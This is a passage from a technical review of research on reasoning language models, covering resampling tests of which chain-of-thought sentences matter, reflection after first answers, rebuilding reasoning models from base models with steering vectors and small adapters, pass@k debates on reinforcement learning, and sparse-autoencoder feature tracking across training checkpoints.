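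Some influences are spread across many sentences, so a search for the single most important sentence would miss them. The same team gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion. They chose 40 questions on which the hint worked, and for each they took a chain that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, supplied the chain's opening sentences and let the model finish. The more of the chain they supplied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had affected many small choices, including how often the model reconsidered, since "Wait" appeared 30% less often with a hint.

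The team also used a lighter form of resampling to study how Qwen3-8B decides whether to interview a job candidate. When the model writes "Therefore, the answer is no", it rejects the candidate 99% of the time, but the sentence has almost no effect because the earlier text has already determined the decision. By contrast, one reminder that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the share of yes decisions by up to 7.5 percentage points. Other researchers have applied resampling to refusals.

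### Reflection after the first answer

That uncertainty management is highly important seems to contradict evidence that reflection rarely changes the answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 chains from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. A language model extracted every line that offered a candidate answer, and human readers judged 94% of a sample of these extractions correct. The researchers counted everything after the first candidate as reflection and checked whether each new candidate differed from the one before it.

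Over 90% of reflections repeated the previous answer, right or wrong. In most cases, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Text after the first candidate answer used between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. The pattern held for distilled models and for models trained with reinforcement learning, including gpt-oss-20b and an updated DeepSeek-R1.

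These percentages understate how useful reflection is, because a model that already has the right answer has nothing to correct. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. Continuing therefore fixed about a fifth of the 19.1% of problems the model would otherwise have gotten wrong, though some of the drop may have come from the detector stopping the model too early. Reflection was still poorly targeted, since the models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

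The two findings are compatible because a few reflections can decide the outcome even if a typical one achieves nothing. In the 66666 example, the model gives 20 bits as its answer before sentence 13, so by Kang's definition the most important sentence in that chain is part of a reflection, a rare one that fixes a wrong answer. Bogdan's team chose problems on which the model was often wrong and ignored the text after the model had settled on an answer, which made such corrections much easier to find. Kang's team counted all reflections, including the many that follow a correct answer.

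Reflection may also be useful as training material. Kang's team fine-tuned two ordinary models on chains cut off after the first, second and so on up to the sixth candidate answer, keeping the total number of tokens equal. Training on the longest chains gave 4.05 points more accuracy than training on the shortest, with 3.75 points coming from better first answers and 0.3 from later corrections. The researchers suspect that the extra text exposes a model to more ways of solving each problem. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect in the two models they compared before and after it. First answers improved by 4.6 and 7.7 points, while the gain from reflection increased by at most 0.3.

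### Steps that seem to do no work

In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) look for steps that contribute nothing. They make small random changes to the numbers in a step, then force the model to answer immediately. They do this once with the earlier text intact and once with its numbers altered too. Their True-Thinking Score averages the two effects on the probability of the model's original answer.

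The second test matters when a step repeats something the model has already worked out. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that altering the step lowers the probability of the answer from 0.98 to 0.97 when the earlier text is intact, and from 0.40 to 0.10 when it isn't. The model doesn't need the step when the earlier text is intact, but can use it otherwise. The score is the average of the two drops, (0.01 + 0.30) ÷ 2 = 0.155.

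Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On MATH, about 35% of steps were decorative for Kimi-K2.6, a large Chinese open model, and nearly 60% for Qwen3.6-35B. Most of these decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but some were self-checks. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME problems, only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. The team also deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's chains and gave the model the remaining steps. The model kept most of its accuracy, but accuracy fell quickly when they deleted high-scoring steps instead.

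This shows that the model can do without those steps when it reads a finished chain, but it may still have needed them to write the chain. A plan can become redundant once the model has carried it out, so the same sentence could have high counterfactual importance and a low True-Thinking Score. Changing numbers is also a poor test of planning sentences, which often contain no numbers.

Scalena and colleagues trained the stopping probes described in the previous section on the results of a simpler test. They cut each chain after every sentence and forced the model to answer. In gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, and this jump was typically 4.6 times the next largest. They call this point the commitment boundary. It came 43% to 68% of the way through gpt-oss-20b's chains, depending on the dataset, but only 13% to 23% of the way through those of Google's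 gemma-4-26B-A4B. After it, the chains often still contained expressions of doubt and rechecking, but the forced answer hardly changed.

To test the boundary, the team altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME chains. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the model kept its answer 61% of the time, compared with 95% when they changed the same share after it. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the first version ended at the boundary and gave the model no later text to help it recover, while the second always contained unaltered reasoning that led to the answer.

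The boundary has the same weakness as forced-answer importance. It marks the point where the answer becomes available, which may be a calculation that an earlier plan made inevitable. Scalena's team cautions against calling the text after the boundary useless. That text could affect the model's confidence or its replies to follow-up questions, and forcing an answer would not reveal either effect.

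*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also places the last influential step before the end of most chains, about 70% to 100% of the way through. These chains had only 6 to 16 steps, so the result may not carry over to reasoning hundreds of sentences long.

The idle share of a chain seems to depend on the problem. Boppana and colleagues compared a probe on DeepSeek-R1's activations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text and tried to tell which answer R1 had reached. On general-knowledge questions, the probe could predict R1's answer long before it was apparent from the text. On one question about the term "New World Order", the probe's confidence was above 90% from the first step, but R1 went through all four options three times. On the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, the probe and Gemini improved at nearly the same rate, which suggests that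 R1 was working out the answer as it wrote. Scalena's team think that the model family matters more than difficulty, and the gap between gemma-4 and gpt-oss supports this. However, they excluded problems that needed no reasoning, where the effect Boppana and colleagues found should be strongest.

These studies use similar words for different questions:

| Study | What the researchers change | How they get the answer | What a low score means |
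|---|---|---|---|
| Bogdan and colleagues | One sentence | The model finishes its reasoning | Other sentences at that point lead to similar answers |
| Macar and colleagues | One idea, wherever it returns | The model finishes its reasoning | The answers stay similar even without the idea |
| Kang and colleagues | Nothing | They read each candidate answer | The new candidate matches the last one |
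| Zhao and colleagues | Numbers in a step and in the earlier text | They force an answer at once | The model doesn't rely on those numbers |
| Scalena and colleagues | Where the chain ends | They force an answer at once | The sentence doesn't change the answer available so far |

A step can also matter only in combination with others. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) uses a separate label, "scaffolding", for tasks on which a chain of thought raises accuracy by over 20 points although individual steps are seldom necessary. If two steps each contain enough to reach the answer, removing either one has no effect, but removing both could greatly reduce accuracy. None of the scores in the table fully accounts for this, though Zhao's second test and Macar's repeated removal each help.

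### The cost and limits of resampling

One of Bogdan's chains, with 144 sentences and 100 continuations from each, requires about 14,400 continuations. If they average half the length of the full chain, the total is roughly 30 million tokens per chain and 600 million for all 20. The number of tokens grows with the square of the chain's length, because a longer chain has more starting points and longer continuations. An 18,000-token chain, which R1 can produce on a hard competition problem, would take more than 500 million tokens alone.

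Boppana's team, who worked with the full R1, consider thorough resampling too computationally demanding for models of that size. Researchers can reduce the compute needed by resampling only selected sentences. In the job-candidate experiment, Macar's team generated only one continuation from each sentence, but did so across 500 chains per prompt and pooled sentences with similar meanings. This gives reliable averages for kinds of sentence, but not for individual sentences in a given chain. Receiver-head scores take even less compute because they require no new text, but they correlate only weakly with resampling results, so they are a rough guide at best.

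Even unlimited resampling would show only how text affects later text. It can show that proposing a decimal conversion changed the answer, but not which layers or heads produced the proposal. It also can't detect a computation that never affects which words the model writes. In the "New World Order" example, resampling would probably give almost every sentence an importance near zero, since R1 seems to have had its answer from the start. That would correctly show that the sentences didn't matter, but finding where the answer came from would require examining R1's activations as it processed the question.

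## Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base model

If reasoning training mostly teaches a model to use abilities it already has, researchers should be able to recover most of the reasoning model's performance by switching those abilities on in the base model, without changing its weights. A single vector was not enough, since Llama-3.1-8B's own backtracking vector did not make it backtrack. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff and colleagues trained several vectors for each base model and used the reasoning model to determine when to apply them. The version they published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026 reaches a different conclusion from the one they posted in October 2025, and the change affects how much can be concluded from the result.

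### The hybrid model

The team distinguishes the kinds of step a model can take, such as calculating or restating the problem, from the decision about when to take them. Their hybrid gets the steps from the base model and the decisions from the reasoning model. They build it in three stages:

1. The reasoning model answers questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. A small SAE sorts its sentences into 5 to 15 categories, and a language model names each category from examples.
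2. The base model reads chains of thought that the reasoning model wrote for 9,794 other questions. Wherever the base model's most likely next token differs from the real one, the SAE labels that position with a category. The team trains one vector per category, added about 37% of the way through the layers, to make the real token more likely. A small network learns how strongly to add it.
3. Both models work through a new problem together. If they predict the same next token, the hybrid writes it. If they disagree, the SAE picks a category from the reasoning model's activations, the hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model, and the base model writes the token it now favours.

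In one example, Qwen2.5-32B has to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| for a quadratic ax² + bx + c that stays between −1 and 1 for x from 0 to 1. It fails on its own. With vectors trained on Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B and applied at about 12% of tokens, it first gets 1, writes that this seems too low, and then tries a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, which gives the correct answer, 17.

The categories are fairly stable. When the team retrained one SAE five times from different random starting points, 93% of the features matched between runs, compared with about 30% in earlier work on large dictionaries. For the 7-billion-parameter Open-Reasoner-Zero model, 14 of the 15 categories matched a human-written label.

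The team measures success by gap recovery:

gap recovery = (hybrid accuracy − base accuracy) ÷ (reasoning model accuracy − base accuracy)

If the base model solves 40% of the problems, the reasoning model 80% and the hybrid 70%, the hybrid has recovered 30 points of the 40-point gap, or 75%. The measure becomes unstable when the gap is small. In the October version, Qwen2.5-14B scored 90.8% on GSM8K and its distilled counterpart 94.2%, so one point of accuracy was 29% of the gap. The smallest distilled model scored 3 points below its base model, so there was no gap to recover.

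### Results for nine pairs of models

Venhoff and colleagues tested the hybrids on GSM8K, MATH-500 and 1,000 other problems from the larger MATH dataset. The hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap on average for the four Open-Reasoner-Zero models, which were trained from their base models with reinforcement learning alone, and 11% for the four R1-Distill models. Among the distilled pairs, the two smallest recovered almost nothing and the two largest about 15% to 20%. These figures average at most 10%, so the reported 11% may be slightly too high. The hybrid for QwQ-32B, which learned from example texts before its reinforcement learning, recovered about 20%.

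The next table shows how often the team had to steer each base model on MATH-500, and the category they used most.

| Reasoning model | Base model | Training | Tokens steered | Most used category (share of steered tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-0.5B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 5.9% | Algebraic manipulation (36%) |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 4.9% | Substitution and computation (19%) |
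| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning | 5.9% | Stepwise analysis (29%) |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | 12.2% | Performing calculations (37%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Imitation | 12.0% | Metacognitive self-prompts (23%) |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Imitation | 12.5% | Restating the question (23%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | Imitation | 12.9% | Problem restatement (82%) |
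| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Imitation | 23.4% | Evaluating expressions (41%) |
| QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Both | 22.7% | Arithmetic computation (27%) |

The hybrids that recovered most needed the least steering, and their most common categories are ordinary steps in a mathematical solution. None of the top three categories for any Open-Reasoner-Zero model is named for backtracking or self-checking, so the 76% is weak evidence on whether base models already have the reflective behaviors that most steering studies examine.

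The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps its base model can already perform, while distillation teaches new ones. They argue by elimination that the difference must lie in the vectors, since the two groups of reasoning models perform similarly at similar sizes and the SAE categories are of similar quality. As further support, they note that the vectors trained on Open-Reasoner-Zero text predicted the reasoning model's tokens better than those trained on distilled models' text. But this isn't an independent finding, because if Open-Reasoner-Zero's text is more like its base model's, its tokens will be easier to predict, whatever mechanisms produced them.

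The vectors for distilled models may also be flawed, because the team cut each training chain off at 2,048 tokens. R1-Distill-Llama-8B averaged nearly twice that on MATH-500 in Galichin and colleagues' tests, so many of its training chains probably stopped around halfway, before much of the checking that follows a first answer. This may partly explain why restating the problem took up 82% of the steered tokens for the 14-billion-parameter model.

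### How the claim changed

The first version, from October 2025, made a broader claim. Venhoff and colleagues reported that hybrids recovered up to 91% of the gap, and concluded that models acquire most of their reasoning mechanisms in pretraining and later learn when to use them. They had not tested any Open-Reasoner-Zero models. The 91% result came from QwQ-32B, and the larger distilled models also did well.

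| Reasoning model | October 2025, MATH-500 | ICML 2026, average of three tests |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91% | About 20% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 57% | About 15–20% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 58% | About 15–20% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 18% | Almost nothing |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4% | Almost nothing |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero (four models) | Not tested | About 76% |

In an intermediate abstract on the conference's website, Venhoff and colleagues report much higher recovery for five models trained with reinforcement learning than for four distilled ones. The fifth reinforcement learning model was presumably QwQ-32B, which the final abstract puts in its own group as a mixed model.

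The method also changed. In the October version, the hybrid tried several strengths at each token and kept the resulting token that the reasoning model rated most probable. For the smaller models, it also varied the span of earlier text, trying up to 50 settings per token. More settings gave better results. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B recovered 58% on MATH-500 with the full search but 39% with a narrower one. In the ICML version, a small network sets the strength based on the base model's own activations. This is a fairer test of what the base model can do, because the reasoning model no longer helps choose the exact token.

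The team also dropped a general vector that captured the overall style of the reasoning model's text, and changed the prompt. In October they asked the base model to explain its reasoning step by step, but in the ICML version they only told it to answer the question. With so many changes at once, it isn't clear which caused the fall from 91% to 20%.

The fall weakens the conclusion about distillation more than the one about reinforcement learning. If the same base model recovers 57% of the gap with one procedure and under 20% with another, the low figure can't show that the base model lacks the mechanisms. A handful of vectors, trained in this particular way, may just have failed to elicit them. Venhoff and colleagues therefore go further than the evidence when they say, in the plain-language summary on the conference page, that imitation taught the models "genuinely new skills".

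There has been little outside replication. Nasvytis (2025), in a *Reproducibility Report* on the October version, only had enough computing power to run the smallest pair of models, and tested it on ten GSM8K problems. The hybrid solved six, the same number as the base model. Some of its correct answers were first marked wrong because the scoring program didn't recognise the format.

### The reasoning model's part in the hybrid

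A hybrid that consults the reasoning model at every token might succeed because the reasoning model is itself solving the problem. Even just knowing where the two models disagree is useful. If the base model is about to write 54 where the answer is 56, the disagreement marks the error, and almost any intervention might then make the base model switch to its second choice.

Venhoff and colleagues argue that so few vectors can't carry memorised answers. That is true of the vectors, but less true of the sequence in which the hybrid applies them. A choice among 15 categories carries up to 3.9 bits of information. A 500-token solution with steering at 12% of its tokens involves 60 such choices, or up to 234 bits, far more than it takes to specify a number like 17. Nobody trained the base model to decode answers from that sequence, so a hidden message is unlikely, and a more realistic worry is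 that the choices supply a steady stream of small corrections.

The controls in the October version give some idea of how large the problem is. They used the pair of models with the best result, Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B, on MATH-500.

| Version | Accuracy | Gain over base model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 63.4% | – |
| General style vector only | 76.8% | 13.4 |
| Trained vectors, categories chosen at random | 77.8% | 14.4 |
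| Random vectors in place of the trained ones | 77.2% | 13.8 |
| Full hybrid | 84.4% | **21.0** |
| QwQ-32B | 86.4% | 23.0 |

The general vector alone recovered 58% of the gap. Choosing the right category at the right time added about 7 points, roughly a third of the total gain. Only that third supports the phrase "learn when" in the title. The rest came from a general push towards the reasoning model's style, probably helped by the reasoning model's influence on each token, which these controls don't appear to have removed. The 7-point figure is also somewhat uncertain, because the same base model's score on the same test differed by 4 points between two October comparisons (59.4% and 63.4%).

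These numbers come from the older procedure, so we can't subtract them from the 76%. Help from the reasoning model is less likely to explain the contrast between training methods. In the ICML experiments, the distilled models and QwQ-32B intervened at least as often as the Open-Reasoner-Zero models, and usually two or three times as often, yet their hybrids recovered much less. If frequent correction were enough, these hybrids should have done best. The remaining possibility is that an Open-Reasoner-Zero model's top-ranked token more often ranks a close second in the base model, so a little steering is enough to produce it. A direct test would replace the reasoning model with a classifier that uses only the base model's activations to decide when to steer.

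Prompting may account for another part of the gap. The base model and the hybrid both received a bare question, while the reasoning models were told to reason step by step and put the answer in a box. Venhoff and colleagues chose the bare prompt so that any reasoning in the hybrid would come from the vectors, but this also credits the vectors with any gains a better prompt would have produced. With the smallest Open-Reasoner-Zero model, 28% of the steered tokens on MATH-500 belonged to the category "Answer Declarations", meaning sentences that simply state the result.

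### One project and one subject

All four models trained purely with reinforcement learning come from the Open-Reasoner-Zero project, and all four distilled models learned from R1. The experiment therefore compares two model families as much as two training methods. Open-Reasoner-Zero probably stayed close to its base models' writing style, while the distilled models adopted R1's conversational style. One vector per category may be enough to steer a model within its existing style but not to change that style.

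The comparison at 32 billion parameters is the best controlled, because Open-Reasoner-Zero, R1-Distill and QwQ all started from Qwen2.5-32B. Open-Reasoner-Zero clearly recovered the most, so differences between base models can't explain the contrast at that size. The comparison at 1.5 billion parameters is less well controlled, because the distilled model came from the mathematics version of Qwen2.5. QwQ's low score also suggests that a model can be hard to rebuild even after plenty of reinforcement learning. Open-Reasoner-Zero may differ because it didn't train on example texts before reinforcement learning.

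Research outside the project offers some support. According to the survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues, Park and colleagues traced circuits in models before and after training and found that supervised fine-tuning and distillation added a set of new attention heads, while GRPO activated far fewer. Studies that sample many answers from base models also provide evidence on whether those models already had the ability. But a hybrid built from R1-Zero, or from any other model trained without examples, would be a more direct check than either.

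The choice of subject can't explain the contrast, because every pair took the same tests, but it does limit what the 76% means. The team trained the vectors partly on science and general reasoning questions, but just over half of the questions came from the MATH training set. All three tests are mathematical, and two draw on the same collection of problems. The SAE for the smallest Open-Reasoner-Zero model has a category for legal findings, but the tests contain no legal questions.

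### Rebuilding with a small adapter

A simpler way to rebuild a reasoning model is to train the base model again while allowing very few changes. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) did this with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*. They kept the model's weights fixed and attached a small adapter to seven matrices in each of its 64 layers, for a total of 448 adapters.

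Each adapter consists of two vectors. The first measures how strongly the input points in one direction, and the second determines what to add to the output. Suppose the first vector is (1, 0) and the second is (0.1, 0.3). For the input (2, 1), the measurement is 2, so the adapter adds (0.2, 0.6). For (0, 5), the measurement is zero and it adds nothing. Unlike a fixed steering vector, an adapter can therefore respond to context without another model telling it when to act. This form is called rank-1 because it is the simplest change one can make to a matrix. (Whether ordinary reinforcement learning makes changes of this form is a separate question about its weights.)

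The team trained the adapters to imitate 1,000 of R1's chains of thought, and compared the result with full training, in which the same data could change every weight. The adapters have less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model, but recovered 73% of the gain from full training on AIME 2024, 86% on MATH-500 and 90% on GPQA-Diamond. On AIME, that was 8 of the 11 extra problems that full training solved.

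These figures seem to conflict with the claim that distillation installs new mechanisms, because a tiny change recovered most of a gain that came entirely from imitating R1. But the experiments differ in several ways, including that Ward and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned model that already scored 83.4% on MATH-500, and used 1,000 examples where DeepSeek had used 800,000. Even a small adapter can add something new if it changes weights, so the high recovery doesn't prove that the ability was already there. It does show that imitating R1 need not involve large changes.

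Since each adapter produces only one number per token, the team could look at what activated it. A language model judged 22% of the adapters to have one clear meaning, about the same as for ordinary neurons, and one adapter responded consistently to "Wait". In an SAE trained on all 448 numbers, 62% of the features were judged clear. Steering with individual adapter directions was inconclusive, because it took more than 50 times the normal strength to have much effect, and the model then tended to backtrack whichever direction the team chose. When the team removed all the adapters in the feed-forward blocks, the model did worse than the original on one of the three tests, while removing the attention adapters left it better than the original.

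### Rebuilding with fixed vectors

Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, restricted training even further. They left the model's weights unchanged and trained only one vector per layer, which the model adds to the residual stream at every token. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, that is 43,008 numbers (28 layers × 1,536 dimensions). They trained the vectors by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers, then compared the results with those of training all the weights the same way.

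A follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), repeated the comparison on six mathematics tests. The table shows selected results from both papers, with recovery calculated with the formula above.

| Starting model | Test | Before training | Vectors only | All weights | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 29.3% | 79.9% | 86.5% | 88% |
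| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 28.7% | 65.3% | 70.4% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 66.0% | 87.2% | 87.2% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH | 32.5% | 50.8% | 52.4% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Six tests | 14.3% | 42.9% | 43.8% | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Six tests | 11.7% | 25.8% | 26.4% | 96% |

Recovery is as high for Llama as for Qwen, which partly addresses the worry that only one project's models can be rebuilt after reinforcement learning. The first paper presents this as evidence that the reasoning skills were already in the base model. That conclusion depends on Sinii and colleagues' explicit assumption that a vector can only strengthen features a model already has.

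High recovery can also come from changes that have little to do with reasoning. In the first paper, an answer counted only if it was correct and inside a box. The plain Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.6% on GSM8K under that rule, probably mostly because it didn't use the box. Vectors raised its score to 73.8%, but some of that gain must come from formatting. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started at 66.0%, so its result is a better measure of how the vectors affect reasoning.

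The follow-up shows that much of the gain is possible without training. The untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 14.3% when it picked tokens at random according to their probabilities, and 24.8% when it always took the most probable one. The fully trained model scored 43.8%. Sinii and colleagues also examined the vector they had trained for the last layer alone, which closed about half of the gap. Its main effect was to make the model begin its answer with "To". When they added "To" to the end of each prompt instead, the untrained model gained 10 to 11 points under either way of choosing tokens. Combining "To" with always taking the most probable token would therefore bring the untrained model to about 35%, roughly 70% of the way from 14.3% to the fully trained model's score.

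Opening words don't explain every gain. A single vector at layer 14 reached 40.0%, well above the prefix's result, and its effect is harder to trace because so many layers follow it. For Llama, the last layer mattered less and the favoured opening was "Step". Still, similar effects may account for much of the gain in a hybrid that recovers three quarters of a gap, particularly when the base model starts from a bare prompt. Venhoff's comparison would be more convincing if the base model had the best available prompt and opening words.

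The vectors also worked in some related models. Those trained on Qwen2.5-1.5B gave its instruction-tuned version 94% of the gain it got from its own vectors. Those trained on Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the plain 7-billion-parameter model 74% of the corresponding gain, but made the instruction-tuned one worse. Useful directions seem to remain effective after only some kinds of further training.

Sinii's results complicate the idea that reinforcement learning teaches a model *when* to reason. Their vectors are the same at every token, so they contain no information about timing, yet they recover nearly the whole gain. Later layers can respond differently to the same vector depending on context, so the base model could supply more of the timing than Venhoff's title suggests. However, Sinii's team limited their Qwen model to about 4,000 tokens in total, far less than R1 uses on a hard problem, and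 timing may matter more in long chains with many chances to backtrack. Adding one constant vector per layer to Qwen2.5-32B, trained to match Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, would show how much of the 76% depends on the reasoning model's decisions.

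## Tracking features through reinforcement learning

The rebuilding experiments compare a base model with a finished reasoning model. Researchers can also compare copies saved during training, called checkpoints, to see how the model's internals change. This gives them another way to investigate whether RLVR draws out abilities the base model already has or adds new ones. That question is still disputed, and most of the evidence comes from sampling many answers from a model.

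### Pass@k and the case for existing ability

Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 1%, and training changes these rates to 90% and zero. Pass@1 rises from 10.5% to 45%. But in 256 attempts the base model will almost certainly solve A and has a 92% chance of solving B (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶), so its pass@256 is about 96%. The trained model's pass@256 is only 50%, because it never solves B.

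To estimate pass@k, researchers draw n answers to a problem, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random set of k includes at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − (sets of k with no correct answer ÷ all sets of k)

With four answers, one of them correct, there are six possible pairs, and three contain no correct answer. Pass@2 is therefore 0.5.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models were better at one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds. The team also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and tested it along the way on competition mathematics:

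| Training steps | Training problems: pass@1 | Training problems: pass@256 | New problems: pass@1 | New problems: pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After step 150, the model kept improving on the problems it trained on but gained little on new ones, and the set of problems it could solve at all shrank. On AIME 2024, a similar 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, however, the trained model solved one that its starting model never did.

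A model given many attempts can also guess the right answer, so the researchers read the chains of thought behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems that the models had solved. The base model had at least one valid chain for 24 of 25 problems and the trained model for 23, so guessing doesn't explain the result there.

Yue and colleagues go further and conclude that the trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model. Their evidence is that the base model assigns a fairly high average probability to the trained model's text. They tested this on only two problems, and an average over hundreds of tokens could hide a few unlikely tokens that determined the answer.

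By contrast, the distilled model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored well above its base model at every number of attempts, which suggests that it had learned something from R1 that the base model lacked or almost never used.

### Longer training and what pass@k leaves out

Liu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *ProRL* (2025), arguing that prolonged reinforcement learning can expand what a model can solve. Both findings could be right, since Yue's team had left open whether a model trained for longer would eventually overtake its base model. Experiments on synthetic tasks by Hu, Gu and colleagues suggest that the outcome also depends on earlier training. Reinforcement learning extended a model's abilities when that training had taught it the separate basic skills, but not when it had consisted of complete solutions.

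*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that GRPO gets no signal from problems the model always fails, so standard RLVR can't learn from the problems that most require new ways of reasoning. The paper argues that a better ordering of problems can overcome this limit.

Most existing models, though, still seem to lose correct answers on more questions than they gain them on during RLVR. *The Invisible Leash?* (2025) compares models question by question before and after training and finds this pattern overall, though it could sample only a limited number of answers per question. Some trained models spread probability across more tokens at each step but reached fewer distinct final answers, so a model can vary its wording more without finding more varied solutions.

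A more basic problem with pass@k as a test of new ability is that the result depends on the number of attempts. If a base model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, 256 samples will almost certainly miss it. If training then raises the rate to one in two, the ability would look new at 256 attempts but not at a million. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, but argue that success within a realistic number of attempts is what matters. On that view, calling an ability new partly means that it has become common enough to be useful.

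A trained model can also have learned something useful that its own pass@k doesn't reveal. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and built a hybrid. The base model wrote the text, except that wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed, the hybrid took the trained model's. That happened at about 4% of tokens. The team tested all three on 120 AIME problems:

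| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| Trained | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| Hybrid | 19.0% | 41.7% | **67.5%** |

The base and trained models tie at 256 attempts, so by Yue's test, training added nothing. But with help from the trained model's choices, the hybrid solved more problems than the trained model did. Its lead over the base model is less certain (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 10.7 points). Zhang and colleagues don't claim that training created new reasoning paths. Their hybrid uses the trained model at every token, as does the one with which Venhoff's team recovered 76% of the gap.

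Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, produced 35% of the gain by itself. Simple rules for inserting "Wait" did not work. Adding it whenever the base model started a new section after a formula lowered accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%. Most of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording, so the trained model's advantage seems to come from many small choices that depend on context.

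### One dictionary for 13 checkpoints

Sampling a model's outputs can't show whether training created a new internal feature or made an old one more active. SAEs could, but features are hard to match between two SAEs trained separately, because they number their features differently and may divide the activations in different ways. Galichin and colleagues ran into this problem.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, avoided the matching problem with a method they call Fixed-SAE Track. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO for 600 steps and kept 13 checkpoints, including the starting model. They then pooled the activations from all 13 and trained one SAE on them, with 12,288 features, of which 32 are active at a time. Feature 4974 therefore means the same direction at every checkpoint, and the researchers can measure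 how its average activation changes:

drift = average activation at the last checkpoint − average activation at the first

About ten features accounted for most of the substantial change. The change was gradual and early, with 86% of the total increase complete by step 50. Drift was also largest near the end of the network, where the biggest change in any feature was 0.060 at layer 27 of 28, compared with 0.013 at layer 6. The residual stream in late layers also contains everything the earlier layers added, so the larger drift there doesn't mean that training mainly changed the late layers.

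The features that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, the markers around formulas, paragraph breaks and the start of new steps. Those that weakened responded to the things and units in a problem, or to connecting phrases. Du and colleagues found that the same kinds of formatting features ranked highest in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

The study can't rule out new features elsewhere. The SAE left about 52% of the variation in the activations unexplained, so a new feature could be in the part it missed. The drift figures also come from the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. The researchers designed a synthetic benchmark with known new features to test whether their method can detect one, but they report no results from it.

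### Why the 80% recovery is mostly about formatting

Du and colleagues report that adding the strengthened features to the original model recovers around 80% of the gain from reinforcement learning. The meaning of this figure depends on how they graded the answers. The training reward required a correct number inside answer tags or a box. In one example, the original model correctly calculated the answer, 7, but left out the tags, so it got no credit. The trained model did essentially the same arithmetic and included the tags.

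The researchers therefore used three measures. Strict accuracy requires a correct answer in the right format, lenient accuracy ignores the format, and the tag rate counts properly formatted answers whether or not they are correct. The table shows the effect of adding the features' directions at layer 27.

| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Tag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
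| Steered, strength 5 | 0.075 | 0.250 | 0.317 |
| Steered, strength 10 | **0.192** | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| Steered, strength 15 | 0.117 | 0.200 | 0.467 |
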